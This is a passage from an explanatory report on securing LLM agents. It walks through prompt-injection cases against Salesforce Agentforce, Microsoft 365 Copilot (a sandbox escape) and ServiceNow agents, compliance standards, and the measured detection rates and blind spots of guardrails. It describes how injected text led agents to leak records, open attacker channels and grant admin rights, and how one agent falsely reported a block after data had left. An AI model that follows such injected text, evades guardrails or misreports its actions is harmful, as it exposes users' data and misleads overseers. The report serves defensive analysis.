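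Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce added after ForcedLeak, failed because it misread some web addresses and left them in the agent's output.

Poireault reports that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), while Antipov describes a browser loading an image from the attacker's server. Both accounts can be true, because a browser must look up a new server's address in DNS before fetching an image from it. The lookup contains the server's name and usually reaches whoever runs the domain, so data inside the name can get out even if the image is blocked. A company can restrict which DNS servers its machines use, but it cannot switch DNS off, because browsers and most business software depend on it.

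Antipov adds that after the data had gone, Agentforce could tell the employee that a security policy had blocked the content. In one variant, Slack delivered the data when it fetched a link to build a preview. Slack's own servers make that request, so an allow-list on the company's network never inspects it. The hostile enquiry also stayed in the database, so each new request about it could trigger the injection again.

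Salesforce received Zenity's report on 1 June. Poireault says Salesforce fixed the address check on 18 August, and Antipov says Zenity had confirmed fixes for the whole chain by 21 September. One of the flaws had let an agent post messages in Slack without approval, so an outsider could have sent phishing messages under the company's name. Risky Slack actions now need a user's confirmation by default. Salesforce has taken the same approach elsewhere, and its *Security Advisories* page recommends that customers require confirmation for sensitive actions they have built themselves. Confirmation helps with actions such as a Slack post or a refund, but not with image loading, because the browser loads images without asking the employee.

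#### ChatMate (2026)

Microsoft 365 Copilot runs code in a sandbox with no internet connection. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026), who works for the data security company Rubrik, shows how hidden text in a document could get around this restriction. When a user asked Copilot about the document, the hidden text led Copilot to run code that escaped from the sandbox to the machine underneath. The code then opened a two-way channel to the attacker, who could type questions into the victim's Copilot session, read the complete answers and decide what to ask next.

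Copilot's sandbox was a container, an isolated environment for running a program, on Kubernetes. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese-language report on a briefing by Lahav, states that the sandbox could not reach the internet but the node, the machine hosting the container, could. In the demonstration, the victim saw only a harmless answer about the document while the attacker asked for every file that contained passwords.

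Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw that allowed the escape. A container that shared its node's network connection could send requests without logging in to a service on the node that should have required a login. The service also failed to restrict file paths properly, which could let an attacker take control of the node. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and recorded no exploitation.

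Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026. Joe Hladik, who runs Rubrik's research team, says the fix came in mid-March (Villamil, 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*), but HeadTopics reports that Microsoft finished the repair on its servers in April and paid a $48,000 bounty. Microsoft published the advisory on 9 June. Copilot's users had nothing to install, but companies that run their own containers on the same Azure service had to update their nodes, including any that had built their own code-running assistant there.

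### Failures that better infrastructure would have prevented

Better infrastructure would have stopped the data leak in all three demonstrations. Salesforce could have renewed a $5 domain, and a correct address check would have removed the links in SalesBleed. Microsoft could have fixed the flaw on the node earlier or kept the node off the internet. A competent platform team could have found any of these defects without knowing what the agent was for.

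But those repairs leave the agent as easy to redirect as before:

| Case | Infrastructure defect | What remains after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | An expired domain on the trusted list | An agent reads text from a public form while it has access to other customers' records |
| SalesBleed | A check that misread some addresses | The same combination of public text and private records |
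| ChatMate | A flaw in the node, and the node's internet connection | Copilot reads text in a document while it has access to the user's mail and files |

The two Salesforce cases come close to a before-and-after test. After the first, Salesforce recovered its domain and added a check on outgoing addresses. A second group of researchers then used the same form to redirect the same kind of agent. For the period between the two cases, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI Agents* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that Capsule Security had taken data out of Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio through public forms by April 2026, and that both companies had issued patches. The entry supports the pattern but gives too little detail to show which control failed.

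ChatMate fits the pattern less well, and is evidence that not all problems with LLM applications lie in their own logic. The escape depended on a flaw in a Microsoft cloud service that could also affect containers unrelated to Copilot, and an ordinary software update fixed it. Lahav said at the briefing that a sandbox for AI is in principle the same as older kinds of containment, and that this one exposed more to attack than it needed to. Even given the NCSC's warnings, sandboxing and patching were still worthwhile for Copilot.

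An attacker might have gained similar control over Copilot even if the sandbox had held. Lahav compares the attack with Reprompt, an earlier attack from the security company Varonis. Reprompt used an internet feature that Microsoft had deliberately given Copilot. The attacker's server received each answer and supplied the next instruction, without any need to break out of a sandbox. Reprompt worked against the consumer version of Copilot, so it doesn't prove that the same route was open in the business version. Later evidence for the business version comes from *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which reported three more attack chains that used incoming emails to steal data. That report came in December 2026, months after Microsoft had repaired the node.

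Closing one exit therefore helps less when the application needs many others. If an application only summarises documents for one person and shows plain text, a platform team might be able to close every exit. The refund assistant needs email, a web page and a payment interface. Its worst flaw doesn't require data to leave, because a stranger would get the £90 voucher for order 4417 through the payment interface, which has to be on the shop's allow-list.

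## Configuration compliance and posture scanning

The payment interface is on the shop's allow-list because somebody put it there, and an auditor can compare that entry with the shop's written policy. The comparison is a configuration check, a yes-or-no test on a snapshot of a system's settings. If $s$ is the snapshot, and each check $c_i$ returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the system complies when

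$$\prod_i c_i(s) = 1,$$

which means that every check has to pass. The refund assistant passes these three:

| Check | Setting | Required | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption on | Encryption of the order database's storage | On | On |
| No public endpoint | Machines that may connect to the order database | Internal only | Internal only |
| Logging on | Record of calls to the payment interface | On | On |

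None of the checks covers who may have a refund for which order. When a stranger gets the £90 voucher for order 4417, the database decrypts the order because the service account has permission to read it, the connection comes from an internal machine, and the log entry looks like one for an honest refund. The scan examines only a snapshot of the configuration, which is the same whether the owner or a stranger makes the request. If the scan runs nightly, a single result covers every permitted and forbidden request until the next night.

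The checks are still worth running. Without the first, a thief with a copy of the disk could read every order, and without the third, nobody could reconstruct what the assistant had paid out.

Posture tools repeat such checks automatically. They read settings through the management interface of a cloud or software service and report any that have drifted from the baseline. Tools with AI modules also read the settings of models and agents. According to Rencore's documentation, the record its governance tool keeps for each AI agent on ServiceNow, the support-ticket platform, includes whether the agent is active, a risk score, and links to its team, model and guardrail settings. An administrator could use this record to find an agent with no guardrail, but would have to look elsewhere for the refund rules.

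### What current standards require

Some requirements in AI security standards concern settings. Others oblige developers to test the application or to model threats, which means working out how somebody might misuse it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, which select controls for one type of system and explain how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

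The refund assistant would need the overlays for generative AI and single agents. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the newest document there was still a January outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as software that screens job applicants. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the first public drafts between April and June 2026 and the final versions in 2027.

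The outline assumes an organisation already meets NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious harm. Four of the outline's sample controls appear below, each with a corresponding question about the refund assistant.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Question for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline configuration | Yes | Do the settings match the written record? |
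| Least privilege | Yes | Does the service account have rights it doesn't need? |
| Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Does the software contain known flaws? |
| Threat modelling | No | How might a stranger obtain somebody else's refund? |

A company can therefore meet the moderate baseline without the control most likely to expose the refund flaw. The overlay would add that control. A developer modelling threats to the assistant would list its actions and work out who may request each one and how the application identifies the requester. The application cannot identify who requested a refund because the call contains no customer identity. It lacks object-level authorisation, a check that the user may act on a specific record.

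Some of the outline's advice doesn't suit LLMs. It recommends parsing incoming data for system commands, much as existing tools identify SQL injection. That may work for a statistical model that scores CVs, but David C's objection to treating prompt injection like SQL injection applies to LLMs.

ETSI, a European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in April 2025 as technical specification TS 104 223. ETSI (2026) announced its successor, the European standard EN 304 223, on 14 January 2026. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the standard sets minimum requirements for everyone in the supply chain, across the whole life of an AI system. The specification is based on a UK government code of practice from January 2025, which covers threat modelling and security testing as well as infrastructure. The code calls for an inventory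 of AI assets and a log of changes to system prompts.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. It requires a process for assessing risks and effects on people, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation follows the standard. A certificate is evidence that the shop has such a process, but the auditors do not test whether an attacker can obtain a refund owed to someone else.

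Requiring threat modeling and testing therefore answers part of the criticism of compliance, if someone who knows the refund rules does the work. An outside auditor can easily confirm that a threat model exists and has a recent date, but that is another yes-or-no check. Judging its quality takes much longer, and a threat model copied from another project might well pass.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises ten NIST tenets from 27 October 2026, under which every agent would have its own accountable identity and minimal, temporary access. NIST says that preventing a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions together. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The refund assistant already has its own account, so it would pass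 a check for a separate identity, but it lacks delegation, a way to tell the payment interface which customer each call is for.

### Settings and behaviour

An application's behaviour can change while its settings stay the same. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* report that the company upgraded the default external models for its AI agents from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. If a customer had selected "Azure OpenAI" as the provider, that setting would not have changed, so a configuration scan would give the same result before and after the upgrade. But the new model might follow an injected instruction that the old one ignored.

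NIST's outline warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and recommends analysing the effects of each change. A check that a setting is within its permitted range does not analyse those effects.

Checking that a setting is on reveals little about whether it stops attacks, even when the setting names the right threat. If prompt injection protection is on, the check confirms only that a filter is running. That protection was on throughout Aaron Costello's tests of ServiceNow, and the attack still worked.

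### The ServiceNow case

AppOmni published Costello's full account of the tests in November 2025. The company sells AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents, so it benefits if customers think the default settings are dangerous. The account is specific enough to follow step by step, and ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour.

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can pass work to each other. When one agent cannot finish a task, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another that can. Costello found that this depended on three settings, all of which allowed it by default:

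1. The language model supported agent discovery, as both of the models on offer did.
2. The agents were in the same team. ServiceNow automatically put agents in one team when an administrator deployed them to the same chat assistant.
3. The agents were "discoverable", a status that each received on publication.

Administrators could easily miss what the third setting did. In May 2025, ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* described it as letting an agent run when the agent matched something a user had said, but did not mention requests from other agents.

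Costello deployed two agents that came with ServiceNow's product, in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets. The other could read, create and update records in many tables. Costello then created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's.

That user submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions to any agent that read it. When the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, the instructions led it to bring in the second. The second agent read a ticket that the ordinary user had no permission to open and copied its contents into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

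The access rules worked as the administrator had configured them. They stopped the user from opening the private ticket directly but let the agents open it, because the agents ran with the administrator's rights. A check of the user's permissions would have passed, and so would a check that only an administrator could start each agent. The leak came from the combination of a public field, an agent that read it, and a second agent that could copy private records.

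Besides the email leak described earlier, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role. AppOmni gives no success rate, so the tests don't show how often these attacks would succeed. The attacker needed an account that could create tickets, and someone with more rights had to set an agent to work on the ticket.

A posture tool that examines agents one at a time cannot find this problem. A team of 12 agents has 12 sets of permissions to check, but 132 ordered pairs in which one agent might pass work to another, plus longer chains. A computer can handle that many combinations without much difficulty, and a tool could flag every team that contains both an agent that reads text from ordinary users and an agent that changes records without approval. But someone has to decide which fields hold text from ordinary users and which records are private, and that depends on how the company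 uses its tickets.

### What ServiceNow changed

ServiceNow considered the behaviour intended, and changed its documentation but not the default. Costello, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), called the discovery alarming because the behaviour was expected under the default options. If a company uses the vendor's defaults as its baseline, a scan will mark the dangerous settings as correct.

ServiceNow responded differently to another of Costello's reports. On 23 October 2025, AppOmni told ServiceNow about a flaw that let outsiders without a login impersonate a user. The flaw received a CVE number, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts by 30 October. A posture tool could then check customers' own installations by comparing version numbers, which was not possible for agent discovery because there was no corrected version.

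After the October report, ServiceNow also removed a powerful example agent from its product, according to AppOmni's account of that flaw. The agent had the same name as the one that copied the private ticket. Removing it takes away a ready-made part of the demonstration, but customers can still build agents with similar powers.

In 2026 ServiceNow tightened the rules on who may start an agent. According to its release notes, agents without their own access rules were previously open by default. Newly activated systems now deny access until an administrator writes a rule, but customers who upgrade an existing system have to opt in. The change would probably not have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator in that attack was entitled to start both agents. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (updated in September 2026) warns that these rules do not define what an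 agent may do, although people often assume they do.

An agent's permissions depend on the identity it runs under, which by default is that of the person who started it. A feature called role filtering can limit which of that person's roles the agent inherits. Role filtering could have kept Costello's agents from handing out the administrator role. It would have been less useful against the copying, since a help-desk agent needs to read and update tickets.

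AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams according to their tasks, and requiring a person to approve any tool call that changes records or sends email. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* calls this approval setting supervised mode. AppOmni says the attack succeeds only when tools run unsupervised. An override, off by default, makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if at least one of them does.

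A posture tool can check all of these settings, so the case is partly an argument for better configuration checks, as AppOmni says. However, a company would have needed to know about the attack before it could write the right check, and the safe value creates extra work. If a help desk's agents update 500 tickets a day and each approval takes a minute, somebody spends more than eight hours a day approving updates.

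### Prompts and tool descriptions

Much of an LLM application's configuration is ordinary prose. ServiceNow's *Define the specialty of an AI agent* explains that the model uses an agent's description, role and list of steps to understand how to use the agent. If someone adds "can also update customer records" to the description, the model may start sending the agent different work, even though no permission has changed.

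The refund assistant should refund only the person who placed the order, but that rule might exist solely as a sentence in the system prompt. If a developer deleted the sentence while shortening the prompt, the next audit would still pass, because its checks cover encryption, network access and logging, none of which depend on the prompt's wording.

NIST's outline would widen the baseline to include models, data pipelines and "model configuration artifacts". NIST wrote it for predictive AI, and it does not discuss system prompts. The UK code's log of prompt changes is more directly useful, because the shop could see who removed the sentence and when.

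A posture tool could go further and compare the prompt with an approved copy. Programs usually do this by calculating a hash, a short value that changes if the text changes:

$$c(s) = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \text{hash}(\text{prompt}) = \text{hash}(\text{approved prompt}).$$

Comparing the deployed prompt with the approved version catches any unapproved edit, even of one letter. It doesn't measure whether the approved prompt was good, and a model can depart from even a good prompt. Tool descriptions from an outside supplier need the same check, since the supplier may change them without notice.

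### Agents outside the inventory

A scanner checks only the systems on its list. Suppose a company has registered 50 agents and 48 of them pass every check, so its dashboard shows 96%. If employees have built another 30 agents that nobody registered, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 60% (48 of 80), if none of those 30 would pass, to 97.5% (78 of 80), if all of them would.

A list of agents in use can also miss agents that are able to run. Administrators generally believed that a ServiceNow agent could run outside testing only after somebody had deployed it to a suitable chat channel. While investigating the October flaw, Costello found that the agent only had to be active and the user only needed the right permissions. An inventory of deployed agents would have missed active agents that had not been deployed to a channel. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for new agents and removing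 unused ones.

ServiceNow's administration page now displays a warning when an agent has no access rules, but only for agents on that platform. An agent that an employee built elsewhere might show up in the company's bills from model providers, its list of access keys or its network traffic. If the agent runs on the employee's laptop under the employee's login, the order database will record its searches as the employee's.

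## Guardrails on prompts and responses

A configuration scan can confirm that the refund assistant's prompt filter is on. How much the filter stops depends on which text reaches it and what the application does with the filter's score.

### From a message to a verdict

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models for its customers, includes a typical guardrail. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence, which would go like this for the refund assistant:

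1. The application sends the prompt and names a guardrail. Bedrock checks the prompt against every policy in that guardrail at the same time. One policy might cover prompt attacks and another personal data.
2. If a policy blocks the prompt, Bedrock discards the model's work and returns a fixed message, such as an apology.
3. Otherwise, Bedrock checks the model's response. It then passes the response on, replaces it with the fixed message or masks the personal data in it.

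A model usually assigns each text $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the guardrail flags the text when $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The customer can normally adjust $\tau$ only through a few named settings. In AWS's prompt-attack filter, "high" filters the most. For violence and similar content, Microsoft describes "high" as flagging only the most severe material, which means less filtering, but its table lists that setting as "most restrictive". A customer would have to test the setting to find out what it does.

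Long text can also cause problems for guardrails. *Prompt Shields*, Microsoft's documentation for its prompt-attack detector, gives a limit of 10,000 characters per check, and longer text produces an error. TrueFoundry's AI gateway avoids the error by splitting the text into pieces of at most 9,500 characters. A supplier's 60,000-character manual would then need seven checks, each scoring only part of it. If each check independently had a 1% chance of flagging harmless text, the guardrail would flag about 6.8% of harmless manuals of that length.

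Guardrails don't always block what they detect. For models, Microsoft lets customers choose whether a detection only attaches a warning to the result or also blocks the text. AWS has a similar detect-only option. For agents, Microsoft offers only blocking, and it says a blocked tool call stops the agent until the user writes again.

Guardrails can also break without anyone noticing. OpenAI explains that when a check in its guardrails library can't run, for instance because someone entered an invalid model name, the library by default reports no violation and lets the request continue. A strict mode raises an error instead. Without it, the shop could have a filter that shows as enabled in every configuration scan but has never scored a message.

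### Classifiers, judges and rules

Products differ mainly in how they reach the verdict.

| Type | How it decides | Delay per check | What it could do for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | A model trained on labelled attacks and harmless text produces a score | About 0.04 seconds | Flag a message that resembles known injections |
| Model as judge | A general LLM follows written instructions and returns a verdict | About 1.4 to 6 seconds | Weigh a long, ambiguous message |
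| Rule-based validator | Ordinary code compares a field with a fixed rule | Negligible | Reject a refund above £100 |

The delays for the classifiers and judges come from *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026). All three work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which uses their judge as a central guardrail for public service chatbots.

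The judge is instructed to ignore any framing, such as a claim that the request is for a novel, and look at the core request. It assigns a draft category and level of harm, then criticises its draft, for instance by checking whether a request it flagged might be an ordinary instruction in assertive language. It then gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. Code converts the verdict and confidence into one of six scores, from 0 for "safe, high confidence" to 1 for "attack, high confidence". With only six scores, moving the threshold changes the results in jumps.

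The judge also considers the whole conversation, so it can connect a harmless opening with a later request that depends on it. But Le and colleagues found that the judge could give different verdicts on the same input, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

Rule-based validators usually work on tool calls, where the data has a fixed structure. AWS describes a strict mode that makes the model's tool parameters fit a schema, so an amount has to be a number and a refund method has to come from a list. AWS notes that this doesn't replace validation in the application. For example, a call that fits the schema can still refund the wrong customer.

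### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a large retailer runs the refund assistant and receives 100,000 inputs a day, 10 of them malicious. Its guardrail flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. On an average day it catches 9.5 attacks and flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless inputs. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

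$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 999.9} \approx 0.94\%.$$

More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the guardrail classifies about 99% of messages correctly. An analyst who spent two minutes on each alert would need almost 34 hours to review one day's alerts. If the guardrail blocks messages instead of raising alerts, it blocks about 1,000 legitimate ones a day.

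Better detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Even if a guardrail caught all 10 attacks, only about 1% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real at 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless input in 10,500.

The retailer can lower that rate by raising the threshold, but then the guardrail misses more attacks. The rates in this table are invented, though the pattern is typical.

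| Threshold | Detection | False alarms | Attacks caught per day | Harmless inputs flagged per day | Real share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 7.0 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 4.0 | 10 | 29% |

Raising the threshold from medium to high lets through 2.5 more attacks a day but wrongly blocks 900 fewer messages from honest customers. That is worth doing if the average missed attack costs less than 360 wrongly blocked messages, or £1,800 at £5 a message. The high threshold is clearly better if the worst outcome is a £100 refund, but probably not if the same assistant could email out the customer database. The right threshold therefore depends on what the application can do, which the guardrail's vendor doesn't know.

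### Measured detection and false alarms

Le and colleagues tested their judge and several other detectors on 159 attacks and 770 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from real traffic to Singapore's public chatbots and deliberately included workflow instructions that resemble attacks. An automated method wrote the attacks and refined them against those chatbots. The false-alarm rates below follow from the precision (the share of flagged prompts that were attacks) and recall (the share of attacks flagged) that the paper reports.

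| Detector | Type | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI | Small classifier | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | LLM trained for safety checks | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Judge | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Judge | 91.8% | 4.8% | 2.02 |
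| GPT-5.1 | Judge | 78.6% | 0.4% | 4.04 |

The judges did far better than the small classifiers. At GPT-5.1's rates, the retailer would catch about 8 of its 10 attacks and flag about 390 harmless inputs a day, so 2% of alerts would be real attacks. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate is based on only three false alarms in 770 prompts, so the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.1%. Ordinary traffic contains fewer harmless prompts designed to trigger false alarms, so a live system would probably raise fewer than these figures. The judges are all models from 2025, and anyone choosing one in late 2026 should repeat the test with newer models.

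Le and colleagues also report precision and recall figures for AWS's prompt-attack filter which imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts. A filter that did this in normal use would be useless, so the test's set-up seems more likely to be at fault than the filter. The paper's conclusion that its judge beats AWS's product therefore has little support.

Combining judges did not always help. A few pairs did better than either judge alone, but all five combinations of four judges did worse than the best three-judge combination within each. Each extra judge also adds its own mistakes.

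In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) tested small models that can run on a local computer. They used 5,000 attack emails from LLMail-Inject, a public competition, and 330 prompts from NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. A customer of the shop might write a similar harmless message: "Please ignore my last message, the crack is in the lid and not the base."

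| Model acting as a simple judge | Attack emails flagged | Harmless NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 95.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (8B) | 59.8% | 9.4% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 17.4% | 0.9% |

Gemma caught nearly every attack but would have angered customers by blocking harmless messages, while Phi allowed almost all harmless text but missed five attacks in six. A vendor could make Phi look excellent by publishing only its result on NotInject, which contains only harmless text, so a filter that allowed every message would score 100%.

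Wu and Maslowski's system, CourtGuard, has one model argue that a prompt is an attack, another argue that it is harmless, and a third decide. With Gemma, this cut false alarms from 41.5% to 26.4%, but detection fell from 95.7% to 73.8%. Raising the detection threshold would have much the same effect. With Phi, CourtGuard raised detection to 25.6% without more false alarms, but it still missed about three in four attacks.

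Scores also depend heavily on whose test set is used. Wu and Maslowski report that Sentinel, a small classifier from the company Qualifire, scored 97.6% on Qualifire's own benchmark and took about 0.02 seconds per prompt. ProtectAI's classifier scored 65.2% on the same benchmark. Sentinel may well be very good, but the retailer would want to see how it performs on the retailer's own messages.

Classifiers tend to do worse on attacks that differ from their training data. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) automatically generated new variants of known attacks and kept those that the detectors missed. Detection by the original detectors fell by about 64%, then improved after they were retrained on the missed variants. The researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company with an interest in this kind of retraining. They also selected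 the variants for evading detection, so the drop reflects performance on hard cases rather than typical attacks.

Researchers also found in 2025 that published defences generally weaken when attackers adapt to them. Wu and Maslowski acknowledge that they tested only fixed, single-message attacks.

### Text that the guardrail does not score

All these tests gave the detector the attack directly. In an LLM application, the attack may arrive in text that the guardrail never receives.

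According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guardrail evaluates ordinary text in prompts and responses when an application uses tools through Converse, one of Bedrock's interfaces. The guardrail does not evaluate tool descriptions, the arguments the model writes into a tool call, or the results the tool returns.

Whether the guardrail can score the supplier's returns sheet depends on how the developers wrote the refund assistant's retrieval code. If the code pastes the sheet into the prompt as text, the guardrail can score it. If the model requests the sheet through a document-search tool, it arrives as a tool result, which the guardrail doesn't score. The guardrail also doesn't score the order number and amount in the refund call, because they are tool arguments.

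Developers can also exclude text by accident. Converse lets them mark parts of a message for checking, which they might do because the filter keeps flagging the shop's own instructions. Once they mark one part, the guardrail skips the unmarked text, although AWS says some filters, such as a list of banned words, may still apply to it. A developer who marked only the customer's message would therefore exclude the returns sheet from the prompt-attack check. On Bedrock's older interface, the filter does not check for prompt attacks at all unless the developer has marked the user's input, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

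Some of these exclusions follow the vendors' advice. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives the example of an application that retrieves search results from trusted sources, where checking only the user's question may be enough. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document checks if they cause false alarms. Both suggestions are reasonable for a company's own manuals. The supplier's returns sheet is harder to classify because the shop trusts the supplier to make kettles but doesn't control who edits the supplier's documents.

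Vendors have added checks to cover tools. Microsoft's agent guardrails can scan tool calls and tool responses as well as the user's message and the final output, though the tool checks were still in preview. These checks work only with certain tools, including Azure AI Search and SharePoint. Microsoft says that configuring them for any other tool has no effect. An agent's guardrail also replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail has no control for tool traffic, that traffic goes unchecked even if the model's guardrail has one.

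AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* offers AWS customers a fix, with code that adds three checkpoints around tools and other external data. Developers have to add the checkpoints but don't have to change the tools.

Agents that pass work to each other create another gap. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the first agent passed instructions to a second, as in Costello's ServiceNow tests, neither guardrail would check those instructions. Developers can also attach guardrails to individual tools, and these run whichever agent calls the tool.

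### Checks that run once or finish too late

A guardrail that checks the right text can still miss an attack if it runs at the wrong time. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported that Copilot's safeguards against data leaks had covered only the initial request. Reprompt, an attack on consumer Copilot, exploited that gap. An outside server kept supplying new instructions, so checking the first prompt could not reveal what data later requests would take. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The general remedy is to check every request and tool call, including those the model starts without a new user message.

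A warning that arrives after an AI agent has acted can help an investigator, but it can't prevent the damage. In 2026, researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with hidden instructions to Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's email. Manus warned its user only after it had run code from the email, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and say the attack no longer works.

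A default setting can also make verdicts arrive late. OpenAI says input guardrails in its toolkit start alongside the model and tool calls by default. This saves time and is harmless if the application only produces text. In the refund assistant, however, the payment interface could receive a refund call before a slow judge had finished checking the customer's message. Developers can make the model wait for the guardrail, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent is too expensive or risky. AWS has a similar trade-off for responses that appear word by word, which it can check before the user sees anything or in the background.

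Each guardrail check adds delay. The kettle refund passes through eight places where a guardrail could run: the customer's message, three tool calls, three tool results and the final reply. Microsoft estimates that each check takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, so all eight would take 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, which most customers would tolerate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, at 1.52 seconds per check, they would take about 12 seconds. The shop might reasonably use a judge on the customer's message and quick rules on the tool calls.

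Blocking a response also costs more than blocking a prompt, though money is a smaller obstacle in this example. AWS charges only for the check when Bedrock blocks a prompt, but when it blocks a response, the customer also pays for generating the response and checking it.

### Categories that do not contain the shop's rules

Even if the shop closes all these gaps and has every message and tool call scored before acting on it, the stranger with order number 4417 can still get the voucher.

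AWS lists six predefined categories for its content filters: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The stranger's message is a polite refund request that doesn't try to change the assistant's instructions, so even a perfect prompt-attack detector should pass it. Microsoft's document check has a fraud category, but it covers hidden commands that cheat the application's user or act without that user's permission, so it doesn't cover this case, where the user is the one cheating.

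Like the refund gateway, the personal-data filter can't distinguish cases that look the same in the text it checks. If the assistant confirms the name and address on an order, the filter detects personal data whether the reader is the order's owner or a neighbour. Masking the data protects the owner from the neighbour, but the owner also gets a message addressed to "{NAME}".

A guardrail also isn't a stable substitute for a rule. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters and advises customers to keep testing them. An update may improve detection overall but still change how a filter classifies a phrase that the shop's customers use every day.

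### What guardrails contribute, and how custom rules extend them

Guardrails are still worth the money. A filter that catches 87% of attacks reduces the retailer's 10 successful attacks a day to about 1.3. Many attackers will reuse published attack text that a classifier catches easily, and the others have to spend time finding wording that works. Guardrails also protect against jailbreaks and abusive output, which generic categories fit well. A company can switch one on in an afternoon, much sooner than it could redesign an application.

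Alerts become more useful when an analyst groups them by customer. Suppose the retailer's 100,000 inputs come from about 33,000 customers who send three messages each, and two attackers who send five each. If each honest message has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, only about 10 honest customers a day will trigger two or more alerts, while both attackers almost certainly will. The analyst can then review about 12 customers, including the two attackers, instead of 1,000 alerts.

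Real false alarms are not independent. A customer whose style triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again, so the list would be longer than 12, though still far shorter than 1,000. The method does little against an attack through the supplier's returns sheet, which may need to succeed only once and isn't part of any customer's chat.

Customers can also add their own rules. AWS lets them ban a topic by writing a short definition and a few sample phrases. In Microsoft's guided set-up, customers answer questions about an agent's users, data and tools, and the system chooses controls based on their answers. Both make the guardrail fit the application better, although Microsoft's set-up still selects from its standard risk categories.

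The shop could write "refunds for orders that the customer did not place" as a banned topic, but the guardrail would still have no information about who placed each order. It might catch a stranger who openly asked for a neighbour's refund. It could also block an honest customer who mentioned that the kettle had been a gift.

Guardrails on tool calls can do more because they can be ordinary code. *adk_guardrail*, a library for building agents in Rust, has a content guardrail that never receives tool calls and a separate tool guardrail that receives the tool's name and arguments before the tool runs. The tool guardrail can allow, refuse or narrow the call. Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails* describes a similar feature for Java applications and lists enforcing business rules as one of its uses. A developer could use either one to cap refunds at £100 without relying on a score threshold or raising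 false alarms.

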